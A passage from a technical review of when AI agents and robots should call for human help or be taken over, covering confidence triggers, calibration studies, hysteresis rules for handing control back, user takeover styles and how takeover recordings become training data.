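2. On a real phone, OS-Atlas-Pro-7B proposes the next action.
3. GPT-4o, which also receives the text and icon positions on the screen, works out its own action. It then grades the agent's action from 1 (certain to fail) to 5 (certain to work).
4. If the grade is 5, the phone carries out the agent's action. Otherwise it carries out GPT-4o's, so the run continues past the agent's mistakes.
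5. The team checks and cleans the recordings, then fine-tunes the agent on 80% of them. The agent learns to write an action and its score as a single piece of text.
6. In use, a score below 4 triggers a call for help.

On the remaining recordings, the finished agent, OS-Kairos, completed 88.2% of tasks. OS-Atlas-Pro-7B completed 14.3% without further training and 55.9% after ordinary fine-tuning with no way to call for help.

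No person took part in the test that produced the 88.2% figure. Whenever the agent called for help, the evaluation replaced its action with the recorded correct one and counted the step as right, so an agent that called for help at every step would have scored 100%.

How often OS-Kairos called for help therefore matters a great deal, and it can be calculated from three other figures in the paper. Judged by GPT-4o's grades, 70.75% of its requests for help and 96.44% of its decisions to carry on alone were justified, and 86.87% of all its decisions were right. These figures imply that it asked for help at about 37% of steps, or roughly twice in a typical five-step task. A large part of the 88.2% consists of correct answers that the evaluation supplied.

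A smaller test on real phones, with 50 instructions, did involve a person.

| Who acted | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| OS-Atlas-Pro-7B alone | 26% |
| GPT-4o alone | 36% |
| OS-Kairos, with GPT-4o helping | 32% |
| OS-Kairos, with a person helping | 70% |

With 50 tasks, the 70% could easily be off by 13 points either way, but the gap to 32% is far larger. The agent was the same in both rows, so the helper accounts for the difference. Current models are much better than GPT-4o and would probably close some of the gap. Still, a result with a model as the helper is a poor guide to what a person would have achieved. Cheng and colleagues used the person's help to finish the tasks and did not retrain the agent on it.

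Wu, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *VeriOS*, object that an agent like OS-Kairos stops without explaining why and leaves the person to operate the screen. Their agent instead asks a question and uses the answer to continue. This spares the person some work, but it produces no demonstration because the person never takes over. Their paper also points to a gap in any confidence trigger, since some situations call for a person even when the agent has no doubt about what to do, such as when it knows exactly which button gives an app access to the user's location. When Wu and colleagues asked existing models to sort screenshots into four kinds of trouble and a "normal" category, the models were right only 47% to 61% of the time. Training raised this to 80%.

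### How many requests are justified

Even a good trigger can produce mostly needless requests if errors are rare. Suppose an agent gets 5 of 100 steps wrong, and its trigger fires on 80% of the wrong steps and 10% of the right ones. The agent will then make 4 requests on wrong steps and about 10 on right ones.

- It catches 4 of the 5 errors.
- It also fires on 9.5 of the 95 right steps, on average.
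- The person therefore receives 13.5 requests, of which about 30% are justified.
- One silent error remains.

The share of requests that are justified falls as the agent improves. With the same trigger and only one wrong step in 100, the person receives 10.7 requests, of which about 7% are justified.

This is also why the 71% for OS-Kairos looks so good. According to GPT-4o's grades, the underlying agent needed help at about 29% of steps. The same three figures imply that the trigger caught about 92% of those steps and fired needlessly on about 15% of the others. On an agent that errs at only 5% of steps, a trigger with those rates would send 19 requests per 100 steps, about a quarter of them justified.

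Untrained models may catch far fewer than 80% of their errors. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, had four open-weight models with 7 to 15 billion parameters solve maths problems and state their confidence after every step. A much stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, marked the first wrong step in each faulty solution. Average confidence at that step was still between 95% and 99.9%. Among steps at the same position in a solution, stated confidence identified errors little or no better than chance (AUROC 0.50 to 0.56). A trigger that waited for confidence to fall by 10 points would have caught 9% of errors for one model, Llama-3.1-8B, and under 2% for the other three. Nearly all the rest would have been silent errors. The models were small and worked without tools, so the results are weak evidence about the largest agents in use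 now.

Theron then changed the numbers by hand. When the text after a wrong step showed a confidence of 10%, the models went on to reach the right answer more often than when it showed 95%, by between 4 and 23 points under the standard instructions. The models could act on doubt but rarely expressed any. The same edit after a *right* step made some of them abandon sound work, at a cost of up to 23 points. Whether an alarm helps on balance therefore depends on its precision, the share of alarms that are justified. The break-even precision is

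π\* = harm on right steps / (gain on wrong steps + harm on right steps).

With instructions to recheck earlier steps whenever confidence was low, Llama-3.1-8B gained 15.9 points on wrong steps and lost 22.8 on right ones, so rechecking helps overall only if at least 59% of alarms come at wrong steps. Across the four models and two sets of instructions, this break-even share ranged from 21% to 81%, so rechecking at the worked example's 30% would help some of these models and hurt others. A person who takes over at a right step will usually do it right again, so a needless takeover mainly wastes the person's time.

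### Confidence halfway through a long task

An alarm also has to come early enough to be useful. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured when in a run the usual signals start to separate success from failure. They tested five open-weight models, with 27 billion to a trillion parameters, on questions that take many web searches to answer. The questions came from the benchmarks BrowseComp, BrowseComp-zh (its Chinese counterpart) and the text-only part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. Each model tried each question eight times, with at most 80 searches and page visits per try. The average run took 14 to 32 steps, depending on the benchmark, and a third to a half of the runs ended in a correct answer.

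At the last step, stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones well, with a mean AUROC of 0.85 across the 15 model-benchmark combinations. No signal had a mean above 0.60 halfway through, and every signal was still below 0.70 at 90% of the way. Using the lowest confidence so far instead of the current one raised the halfway figure only to 0.62, and classifiers that combined five signals never beat stated confidence alone. Agreement between the eight runs performed nearly as well as final-step confidence in most cases, but it is also available only at the end.

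The trigger in the worked example also has an AUROC of 0.85, which for a yes-or-no alarm is the average of the share of errors caught (0.8) and the share of right steps left alone (0.9). At an AUROC of 0.60 and the same false-alarm rate, it would catch only 30% of errors instead of 80%. The comparison is loose because Li, Yu and colleagues scored whole runs rather than single steps.

Their explanation is *path switching*. The agent often drops one line of search and starts another, so its confidence halfway through may apply to a line it later abandons. In one BrowseComp run, the question asked for a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. The agent searched first for headmasters who became ambassadors, then for headmasters of Nobel laureates, then for both clues together, and its confidence fell from 70 to 55. At the next step it opened a page about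 the right man and its confidence rose to 85, then ended at 95. A trigger set at 60 would have called in a person one step before the agent found that page.

Such switches are common. The team searched the runs for phrases such as "let me try a different approach" and found at least one in 87% of BrowseComp runs, with an average of 8.5 per run. The search misses about a quarter of switches, so the true numbers are higher. Before the last switch in a run, confidence had almost no correlation with the outcome (below 0.15). Five steps after it, the correlation was between 0.3 and 0.5. The team checked one model by question difficulty, and the pattern held for easy, medium and hard questions. However, the steps after the last switch are also nearer the end of the run, when the agent has read more and has an answer to judge. The analysis doesn't separate that effect from switching, so switching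 plausibly explains part of the difference but may not explain all of it.

The wording of the question could also explain the weak early signal. In the main experiment, the instructions asked how likely the *current step* was to turn up useful information, which is an odd basis for judging a whole run. Li, Yu and colleagues therefore tested one model with two other wordings, both asking how likely the current path was to lead to the correct final answer. The signal was again weak for most of the run and rose steeply at the end.

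Stated confidence was also far too high. Halfway through, it averaged 77%, but only 31% of those runs succeeded. Flagging every run with confidence below 80% at that point would have caught 62% of the failing runs, and 68% of the flagged runs would have been failures. Flagging runs at random would have been nearly as accurate, since 62% of all runs failed. At the last step, the same threshold would have caught only 46% of the failing runs, but 95% of the flagged runs would have been failures.

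The team then compared two ways of acting on low confidence. In one, the agent stopped mid-run to reflect and replan whenever its confidence fell below 80. In the other, it finished the run and, if its final confidence was below 90, started again from scratch with a note that its previous answer was probably wrong. For the same number of steps, retrying gave more correct answers with both models and on all three benchmarks.

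In both methods the agent works without human help, so the result doesn't show that a person should wait until the end to step in. Someone who knows the subject can supply information that the agent can't get by reflecting. Retrying also requires a task that the agent can repeat without consequences, which is usually true of web research but not of submitting an expense claim. Waiting affects the data too, because a person who steps in after a failed run has to redo the task or find where it went wrong before there is anything to record as a demonstration.

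### Whether training brings the warning forward

The five models in *Last Step Matters* had no training in predicting their own success. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, supplied such training to a 7-billion-parameter model in three simulated text environments: household chores, a text adventure and an online shop. The agent states a confidence c between 0 and 1 at every step. Once the run is over, Y is 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed, and each step earns the reward

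r = 1 − (c − Y)².

If the true chance of success is p and the agent states a confidence of c, the expected reward is 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)², which is highest when the agent reports its chances honestly (c = p). An agent with a 20% chance of success earns 0.84 on average by stating 0.2, but only 0.35 by stating 0.9. The labels require no extra runs because the training method already runs each task several times.

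After training on recorded runs, the AUROC of the agent's confidence rose from 0.52 to 0.68 for the chores, from 0.58 to 0.72 for the text adventure and from 0.46 to 0.85 for the shop. Pooling early and late steps inflates these figures, because failing runs tend to last longer and a late step therefore probably belongs to a failing run. Hathidara built a predictor that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output, and it reached 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80. After controlling for both, the trained confidence still had an AUROC of 0.63, 0.68 and 0.81, while the untrained confidence was near 0.50. So training did add information beyond step number and length, most clearly in the shop. The same training made token entropy nearly useless as a warning.

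Hathidara also trained an agent live on the chores and looked only at its first three steps, where the step number is almost no help in predicting success. On those steps, the AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, depending on the version of the reward. The gap between stated confidence and actual success also shrank, from 0.42 to below 0.12, mostly because the agent learned to state lower confidence. It completed only about 20% of its tasks both before and after training.

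The agent had learned which *tasks* it would fail. When Hathidara compared good and bad attempts at the same task, training did not reliably improve the agent's ability to tell them apart on the chores. In the text adventure there was a small gain over the first three steps (0.07), which faded later in the run. If an agent in a takeover system flags a hopeless task at the first step, a person can demonstrate the whole task. That recording is useful, but it resembles an ordinary demonstration made in advance. It contains few of the difficult situations that the agent's own actions would have led to, which DAgger was designed to collect.

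### Task length and task type

The headline numbers, at most 0.60 halfway through a run for Li, Yu and colleagues and up to 0.85 for Hathidara, measure different things. Li, Yu and colleagues compared runs at the same fraction of their length, which removes most of the help that the step number gives. Hathidara's closest equivalent is the range of 0.74 to 0.79 for the first three steps of live runs. The figure for the untrained agent was already 0.69 there, well above the halfway figure for web research, so roughly half of the remaining difference existed before any training.

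That half most likely comes from the kind of task. A web search changes nothing, so an agent can drop a line of inquiry without consequence. A command that deletes a file or alters a program limits what the agent can do next, and an early mistake is more likely to show in the result. Li, Yu and colleagues tested this by giving three of their models 89 command-line tasks. The table shows the AUROC of stated confidence, with the research figures averaged over the three benchmarks.

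| Model | Research, halfway | Research, end | Command line, halfway | Command line, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.56 | 0.88 | not tested | not tested |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.67 | 0.82 | not tested | not tested |

Warnings from all three models were better halfway through the command-line tasks, by 0.07 to 0.20. The models also changed direction in fewer runs, half compared with 87% on BrowseComp. An agent that fills in forms is probably closer to the command-line tasks than to web research, since each entry changes the draft, but these studies didn't test one.

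Task length may also matter, because a longer task leaves more room for changes of direction. None of these experiments varied length while keeping the type of task the same, so its share of the effect is unknown.

Monitoring an agent with a second model may detect failure earlier than relying on the agent's own confidence. In a small test on BrowseComp, Li, Yu and colleagues had GLM-5.1 read GLM-4.7's unfinished runs and look for signs such as repeated failed searches. Halfway through the runs, the monitor had an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.56 for the agent's own confidence. By the end, the agent's confidence was the better predictor, with an AUROC of 0.93 compared with 0.81 for the monitor. The robot trigger in *Reward-DAgger* similarly tracks task progress and ignores the policy's assessment of its own actions.

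### Errors that agents fix by themselves

Even when an alarm correctly flags an error, human help may not be needed, because the agent may fix the error itself. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) collected 1,259 recorded runs of agents using desktop programs and websites, and identified 1,403 errors. Two language models proposed the labels, and three researchers checked every one. The agents resolved 725 of the errors (52%) without help. In one run, an agent looking for flights typed the departure airport into the browser's address bar, noticed the mistake at the next step, and later reopened the airline's site to start the query again.

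Recovery was usually quick, with a median of two steps on the desktop and three on the web, though one error took 78 steps to resolve. On the desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet resolved 46% of its errors and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 resolved 66%. A trigger that waited two or three steps before calling a person would avoid many needless takeovers, and would avoid more as agents improve. But waiting is a bad idea where a single step can send money or delete a record.

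Duan and colleagues also trained a predictor to identify, from the five most recent steps, errors that would not resolve themselves. It caught between 59% and 75% of these errors, depending on the agent, and about 70% of its warnings were correct. They did not test any interventions. A helper might also be unable to fix a persistent error, and ten seconds of a person's help might be worthwhile even when the agent would have fixed the error itself in ten steps.

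### Learning where help changes the result

To know whether help pays off, someone has to try it and compare. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *From Uncertainty to Action*, did so on a large scale. They took 1,864 runs by two open-weight agents, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-35B, in three settings: simulated phone apps, household chores and an online shop. At every step except the last, they rewound the run, inserted a piece of help and let the agent continue to the end. If S is the final score of a run τ, the value of help at step t is

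Δ(τ, t) = S(τ with help at step t) − S(τ).

They repeated this with four kinds of help, for about 82,000 continuations in all. Three were written advice: the agent's own reflection, a critic's comments, or guidance drawn from past failures. In the fourth, a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, wrote the next action and the agent carried it out. This is the closest to a takeover, but it lasts only one step and involves no person.

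Uncertainty identified failing runs moderately well. A classifier that used 14 signals from a completed run in the phone apps had an AUROC of up to 0.73. But the signals that were best at identifying a failing run were no better than the others at finding the step where help would have rescued it, and for one agent they tended to be worse. The most useful signal for finding that step was the probability the model gave to "true" when asked whether its own output was true. In a typical failed run, its ranking of the steps had a correlation of only 0.15 with their measured value. In runs that help could save, the most valuable steps were in the middle, but the first clear mistake tended to come later, in the last third.

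Help also did harm when it came at a random step of a run that was going to succeed. Every kind of help lowered the average score of these runs, by as much as 0.14 for Gemma and 0.32 for Qwen on a scale from 0 to 1. A system that helps whenever the agent seems unsure will interrupt many such runs.

Li, Duan and colleagues therefore trained a predictor, VoS (for "value of steering"), directly on the measured values of Δ. In live use, it intervenes at the first step where the predicted value exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, the developers choose what share of successful training runs they are willing to disturb, between 5% and 30%, and take the matching percentile of those runs' highest predictions. This is the same idea as the conformal thresholds for robots, but without a formal guarantee. With the advice drawn from past failures, VoS improved on the unaided agent in all 12 combinations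 of setting, agent and mode (live, or rewinding after the run), by 7.8 points on average. It beat the best of five earlier triggers in 11 of them, by 2.9 points on average.

In live use, Qwen's success rate rose from 52.5% to 71.1% on the chores but only from 65.5% to 66.6% in the phone apps. Gemma's live success rate in the phone apps was 69.0% without help, 72.5% with a predictor trained on whether the run failed, and 73.6% with the same predictor trained on the value of help. The gap between the two training methods was much larger when the system could rewind after the run, with success rates of 69.3% for failure labels and 73.4% for measured values.

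Copying this method with human helpers would be too expensive, because building the table of outcomes requires help at every step of every run, including steps where it turns out to be useless, for a total of 82,000 takeovers. Using a model as the helper is cheaper, but the resulting table may identify the wrong steps for a person to correct. The steps worth correcting already differed widely among the four kinds of help, with correlations between 0.02 and 0.19.

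## Handing control over and giving it back

After a trigger fires, the agent has to stop cleanly, and the person has to find out what it was doing. A person or a rule must then determine when the agent can resume. These steps affect how much of the person's time a takeover takes up and what the recording contains.

### Stopping the agent and briefing the person

*HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how handover works when two people supervise twelve robots. One, the teleoperator, controls robots remotely through a virtual-reality device. The other, the floor operator, moves among the robots, resets their workspaces and calls for takeovers. A trained network can also call for a takeover.

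Each robot normally works through a queue of movements from a central server. When a takeover signal arrives, the robot's software deletes the rest of the queue, because the robot might otherwise carry out movements planned for a situation that the teleoperator has since changed. The software also puts the robot on standby, and the teleoperator gains control only once the virtual-reality device is sending data.

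When an agent uses a computer, the person taking over mainly needs to know what it was about to do and why. *CowPilot* (Huq, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a browser extension that previews every action. It highlights the button or text field the agent has chosen and shows the agent's reason. The person can reject the action or pause the agent and take over. In *ProSoftArena* (2026), a benchmark of tasks in professional software such as AutoCAD and Excel, an agent that requests help must state its reason and the exact action it wants the person to perform.

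### If nobody answers

The simplest rule is for the agent to wait for a person. *LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) assumes that the robot can pause its task until a person is ready. CowPilot instead carries out a proposed action unless the person objects within five seconds. This spares the person from approving every click, but the agent continues unsupervised if the person steps away.

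An agent can also do other work while it waits for a person. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one person, who is available only some of the time. After asking a question, an agent can work on parts of its task that don't depend on the answer. It can also search old records for the answer and withdraw the question if it finds one. In this model, an agent with plenty of other work can be better off asking early, since the answer may arrive while it is busy. The model covers questions, not takeovers, but an expense agent that needs help with one form could likewise prepare the next one while it waits.

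When several agents are waiting, someone has to rank them. In Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), *Fleet-DAgger*, the software gives every robot a priority score at each step and sends any free person to the robot with the highest score. A person who has started a takeover stays for a minimum time. The best-performing version ranks robots in this order:

1. robots that are stuck and need a person to reset them
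2. robots whose policy is uncertain
3. robots that are likely to get stuck soon

At the start of training, people instead leave stuck robots idle and demonstrate to the others, because a robot with a poor policy is likely to get stuck again after a reset.

Hoque and colleagues tested this with 100 simulated robots and ten trained programs acting as supervisors. They divided the number of completed tasks by the time supervisors spent helping, and their ranking scored up to 8.8 times as high as the alternatives. With four real robot arms and two people, it scored only slightly higher than the alternatives. One likely reason is that uncertainty is a poorer guide when the demonstrations come from people, who vary their choices. The method also assumes that a person can switch to another robot and understand its situation instantly.

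Wang and colleagues proved that, in their model, no ranking that scores each agent separately is always optimal, because the penalty for making one agent wait depends on which others are waiting. Their method estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. Across 864 synthetic cases, it reduced the combined penalty for delays, searches and interruptions by 18% to 31% on average compared with three standard rules.

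A system can avoid some calls for help by checking whether the person will be available before it starts a task. *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help* (2026) found, in a model of hospital delivery robots, that checking whether staff would be free to receive a delivery halved the calls to staff and improved the service. Those robots hand over goods rather than control, but the scheduling problem is similar.

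### A stricter test for giving control back

SafeDAgger, the driving method that predicts disagreement with the expert, uses the same limit for starting and ending a takeover. If the prediction hovers near that limit, control flips back and forth. LazyDAgger therefore uses separate limits for starting and ending a takeover, an approach called *hysteresis*. A thermostat does the same when it turns the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21.

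Under LazyDAgger, a person takes over when the predicted disagreement between their action and the robot's proposed action reaches a limit, β_H. The person hands control back when the actual disagreement falls below a lower limit, β_R. ThriftyDAgger later added a risk check to this rule.

Suppose β_H is 0.30, β_R is 0.10, and the disagreement over eight steps is 0.25, 0.32, 0.28, 0.31, 0.27, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. With the single limit of 0.30, the person acts at steps 2, 4 and 6, and control changes hands six times. With both limits, the person acts from step 2 to step 8, and control changes hands twice. Hoque and colleagues define the burden on the person as

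B = L · C + D,

where C is the number of switches, D is the number of human actions, and L is the time one switch takes, measured in actions. The burden is 6L + 3 with one limit and 2L + 7 with two, so two limits are cheaper whenever a switch takes longer than a single action. If the employee needs the time of five actions to find the right window and read the form, the burdens are 33 and 17.

In three simulated walking and running tasks, with trained programs as supervisors, LazyDAgger made 46% to 79% fewer switches than SafeDAgger. But its takeovers are longer, so it did not always reduce the supervisor's burden. On one task, it did so only if a switch took longer than 7.6 actions. LazyDAgger also adds random noise to the supervisor's actions during training so that the recordings cover more situations. Removing the noise made the policies worse.

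A person supervised the test on a real robot, which had to smooth, align and fold a piece of fabric. The policy was not retrained during this test, so the results concern only the switching rules.

| Over ten attempts | SafeDAgger's rule | LazyDAgger's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Successes | 2 | 8 |
| Switches | 53 | 21 |
| Human actions | 34 | 43 |

SafeDAgger's rule often returned control before the robot was past the difficult part. In both of LazyDAgger's failures, the robot never asked for help, although its action would have differed greatly from the person's. Hysteresis can't prevent these errors because it takes effect only after a takeover has begun.

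### Hysteresis between two language models

In Xia, Sun and colleagues (2026), *DASH-OPD*, both parties are language models, and no person is involved. A small student model learns to do tasks in text environments, and a larger teacher model takes over when the student drifts off course. After each of the student's turns, the teacher calculates how likely it would have been to write the same action. The disagreement is

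d = average over the action's tokens of (log p_student − log p_teacher).

The software converts d into a score z, the number of standard deviations above its average so far in the run. It then adds up the scores:

D_t = max(D_{t−1} + z_t, 0).

The teacher takes over when D exceeds a tenth of the maximum number of turns, which is 3 in a task of up to 30 turns. Three successive scores of 1.1 would trigger a takeover, but a single score of 1.1 followed by normal turns would not. The teacher also takes over if the student repeats an action or gets the same observation for three turns in a row.

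While the teacher acts, the student scores the teacher's actions in the same way, and unusually low disagreement counts as evidence of recovery. The student resumes when this evidence exceeds 1 (in a 30-turn task) and the teacher has acted for at least two turns. The return threshold is lower than the takeover threshold, unlike in LazyDAgger, where the return test is stricter, but the two thresholds apply to different evidence. The method prevents rapid switching by accumulating evidence over several turns and keeping the teacher in control for at least two.

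An earlier method, Guided-OPD, decides at random who acts at each turn. DASH-OPD needed 49% to 74% fewer switches, depending on the task and the size of the student. It also produced better students. The larger student completed 41.2% of 274 simulated household tasks, compared with 37.6% for the best rival method. Each figure comes from a single training run.

Giving control back seems to have mattered as much as taking it over. When Xia and colleagues let the teacher take over but never give control back, the larger student's success rate on the household tasks was 36.1%, about the same as with no takeovers at all (36.5%). On a set of science tasks, takeovers without a return still helped, raising the result from 16.4% to 20.1%, but the full method reached 22.4%.

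### Telling the agent what the person did

If the agent doesn't know why the screen has changed when it resumes, it may repeat or undo the person's work. A browser can report everything the person did, but in the wrong form for the agent. Typing an amount may produce a separate event for each key press, and moving the mouse across the page produces meaningless events.

CowPilot starts listening for these events when the person pauses the agent. It then translates them into the actions the agent itself can take:

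| Browser event | Agent's action |
|---|---|
| click | click(element) |
| mouseover | hover(element) |
| input | type(element, text) |
| wheel | scroll(direction) |
| change of page address | goto(address) |

GPT-4o removes irrelevant events and translates the rest into actions. In the expense example, several key presses and mouse movements might become one action, type(deduction field, "12.50"). The translated actions join the agent's history, and when the person presses "resume", the agent chooses its next action based on both its own steps and the person's.

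Huq and colleagues tested the extension on 27 web tasks, with three of the authors acting as the users. With GPT-4o as the agent, the person and agent together completed 95% of tasks, compared with 48% for the agent alone and 89% for people alone. The person performed about one step in seven. The pair's six-point lead over people alone amounts to fewer than two tasks, and the users knew the system well, so the safer conclusion is that the pair did about as well as a person alone, with far fewer human steps. The step count doesn't include the effort of watching the agent.

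### Takeover by choice and takeover by request

*ProSoftArena* compares human gating with agent gating. In human gating, an expert watches the agent, takes control after a serious error or before an irreversible action, and then gives control back. In agent gating, the agent has an extra "ask" action, and the expert does whatever it requests. The comparison used only tasks in VSCode, a code editor. Basic tasks involve a single function of the program, while full tasks require a series of operations.

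| Agent and tasks | Alone | Agent requests help | Expert takes over | Expert's time per task, by request | Expert's time per task, by takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, basic | 55.6% | 55.6% | 100% | 0 s | 16.0 s |
| GPT-5, full | 26.7% | 33.3% | 73.3% | 2.7 s | 47.5 s |
| Qwen2.5-VL, basic | 38.9% | 38.9% | 100% | 0 s | 20.8 s |
| Qwen2.5-VL, full | 6.7% | 13.3% | 66.7% | 2.6 s | 62.4 s |

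The agents rarely asked the expert to take over. GPT-5 made no requests on the basic tasks, although it failed nearly half of them. On the full tasks, it made 0.3 requests per task, whereas the expert chose to step in 2.9 times per task. The success rates are consistent with about 18 basic tasks and 15 full tasks, so the gain from requests on the full tasks is probably one task for each model.

The gains from expert takeovers were also large partly because the expert did so much of the work. People needed 83 seconds on average to do a full task by themselves across all the programs in the benchmark. The VSCode tasks may be shorter or longer, but the expert spent 48 to 62 seconds in active control, plus the time spent watching, so takeovers may have saved little effort. The test doesn't show how well agent gating would work with a better trigger, because both agents had to decide for themselves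 when to use the "ask" action and neither had been trained to do so. Newer models may ask more often.

### Why people step in, and whether they give control back

Ordinary users behave less neatly than experts following a protocol. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Huq, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people using CowPilot with GPT-4o. Each person did ten set tasks, such as finding a flight within a budget, and ten of their own choice. Their dataset, CowCorpus, contains 400 runs with 2,748 agent steps and 1,476 human steps. The human total is doubtful, because the paper's averages per run (1.6 human steps on set tasks and 0.9 on the others) imply only about 500.

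People stepped in for several reasons:

- The agent made a mistake, such as choosing a filter before it had searched for the product, or it was repeating the same useless action.
- It ignored a requirement, such as a price limit, or the person had never stated one. Some participants realised that they cared about the brand of toothpaste only when they saw the agent choosing another.
- The website was too difficult for the agent, for example because of a drop-down menu or a test to prove that the user is human.
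- The person expected a mistake from an earlier attempt and wanted to prevent it.

These reasons matter for training because a user who corrects a wrong click shows the agent what it should have done, while one who switches to a different toothpaste is only expressing a personal preference.

Huq and colleagues then grouped the participants by how often they stepped in, how many steps they took, how late in the task they acted, and how often they gave control back. The last measure is the *handback rate*, the share of takeovers after which the agent performs at least one more action. If a person takes over ten times and the agent acts again after three of them, the rate is 0.3. There were four styles:

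- *Hands-off* users almost never stepped in.
- *Hands-on* users stepped in often, usually late in the task, and gave control back some of the time.
- *Collaborative* users made short, early corrections and nearly always gave control back.
- *Takeover* users stepped in rarely and late, then tended to finish the task themselves.

The researchers set the number of groups to four in advance and had a small sample of 20 people, so other studies may well find different groups.

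A low handback rate changes what an agent can learn from the recordings. If the expense agent gets stuck on the deduction field and the employee then completes the whole form, the demonstration contains one difficult step and perhaps ten easy ones that the agent could have done. It also hides later mistakes, such as the wrong approver the agent would have chosen on the final page. The claim goes through correctly because the employee finished it, so its success is little evidence of the agent's ability.

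If the agent gets control back quickly, it has to act on the corrected form. Its next mistake can then trigger another takeover, which adds another situation the agent reached by itself to the training data. The results of *DASH-OPD* fit this account, although the student in that paper also trained on its own turns.

However, late takeovers automatically lower the rate, because a person who steps in on the last step can't usefully give control back. The rate also depends on the agent. In the CowPilot tests, the person took the final step in about 43% of tasks with GPT-4o as the agent, but in about 76% with Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model. A low rate may mean that the person has good reason not to trust the agent with the rest of the task.

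### Predicting when a user will step in

In the CowCorpus study, Huq and colleagues also trained models to predict, before each agent action, whether the user was about to take over. They report that training raised accuracy by 61.4 to 63.4 percentage points. Before training, the larger model, Gemma 27B, predicted a takeover at nearly every step. Its accuracy rose from 23.9% to 85.3%.

A rule that never predicts a takeover also scores 85.3%, because people intervened at only 37 of the 251 steps in the test set. The trained model flagged about 16 steps, about 8 of them correctly, so it missed about 29 interventions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, without special training, caught about 16 interventions but flagged about 75 steps. The trained model interrupts less, but a system that relied on it alone would miss most of the moments when users want control.

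The researchers then built the predictor into the browser extension, which prompted the user only when a takeover seemed likely. Sixteen people used it, four of them from the original group. Their ratings on six questions were 36.8% higher on average than the original group's ratings of CowPilot. For instance, agreement that the agent saved time rose from 4.05 to 5.25 out of 7. The twelve newcomers never tried the older version, and the ratings measure how people felt about the system, not whether it completed more tasks.

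### Takeovers that leave no record

A takeover yields a demonstration only if the software records it, and commercial products may have good reason not to. OpenAI's early web agent, Operator, returned control to the user when it got stuck, and Futurism reported that it also entered a "takeover mode" when it needed a username or password. Its successor, ChatGPT agent, paused at a login and prompted the user to take over its browser. According to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent*, the system took no screenshots while the user was in control, to protect passwords and other sensitive data.

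A takeover under this rule leaves one screenshot from before and one from after, with no record of the actions in between. When the agent got control back, it tried to continue from where it had stopped, but sometimes had to restart the run or ask the user to take over again. Cookies stayed in the browser, so the agent could remain logged in without ever seeing the password.

The rule covered everything the user did while in control, so if someone took over to enter a card number and also corrected the delivery address, neither was recorded. CowPilot's listeners, by contrast, attach to text fields and would record a password like any other text unless the developers excluded it. In CowCorpus, participants decided which recordings to share.

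Even when a run is recorded, the developer may not be allowed to train on it. By default, OpenAI did not train on data from its business plans, and individual subscribers could turn training off. OpenAI has since discontinued ChatGPT agent and directs users to ChatGPT Work and a cloud browser, whose recording rules may differ.

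## Turning a takeover into training data

The recording of a takeover contains the agent's steps before the person took over, including the mistake, followed by the person's actions and whatever the agent did after the handback. Training methods differ mainly in how they use the agent's steps.

In an invented run of 80 steps, a robot arm has to fit a gear onto a shaft.

- Steps 1–40: the robot picks up the gear and carries it to the shaft.
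- Steps 41–55: it tilts the gear and keeps pushing it crookedly against the shaft.
- Steps 56–65: a person takes over, straightens the gear and slides it on.
- Steps 66–80: after the handback, the robot presses the gear down and moves its arm away.

The table shows what six training rules do with each part.

| Rule | Steps 1–40 (robot) | Steps 41–55 (robot, crooked) | Steps 56–65 (person) | Steps 66–80 (robot) |
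|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the person only | ignore | ignore | copy | ignore |
| Weight by segment | copy, low weight | ignore | copy, high weight | copy, low weight |
| Penalise the takeover | reward 0 | reward −1 at step 55, otherwise 0 | reward 0 | reward 0 |
| Label by estimated value | label good or bad | label good or bad | always label good | label good or bad |
| Reward the person's steps | task reward | task reward | task reward plus a bonus | task reward |
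| Weight by progress | copy if it helped | ignore | copy if it helped | copy if it helped |

HG-DAgger follows the first rule. It uses only 10 of the 80 steps and discards the evidence of where the robot went wrong.

Three of the six rules are versions of one formula, the weighted imitation loss:

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ_i w_i · log π_θ(a_i | s_i).

Here π_θ(a_i | s_i) is the probability that a policy with parameters θ assigns to the recorded action a_i in situation s_i, and w_i is the weight of that step. If every weight is 1, this is behaviour cloning, and the robot also learns to push gears crookedly. HG-DAgger sets the weight to 1 for the person's steps and 0 for the robot's.

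### A weight for each segment

Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, present Sirius, a system that sorts recorded steps into four classes. If P(c) is the share of the data in class c and P\*(c) is the share the developers want it to have, each step in the class gets the weight

w(c) = P\*(c) / P(c).

Sirius raises the weight of takeovers until they make up half of the data, gives the steps just before a takeover zero weight, and leaves the share of ordinary demonstrations unchanged. The robot's other steps make up the rest. For a training set of the gear run and 20 steps of ordinary demonstration, the weights are as follows.

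| Class | Steps | P | P\* | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary demonstration | 20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1 |
| Takeover | 10 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 5 |
| Robot, just before the takeover | 15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Robot, other steps | 55 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.55 |

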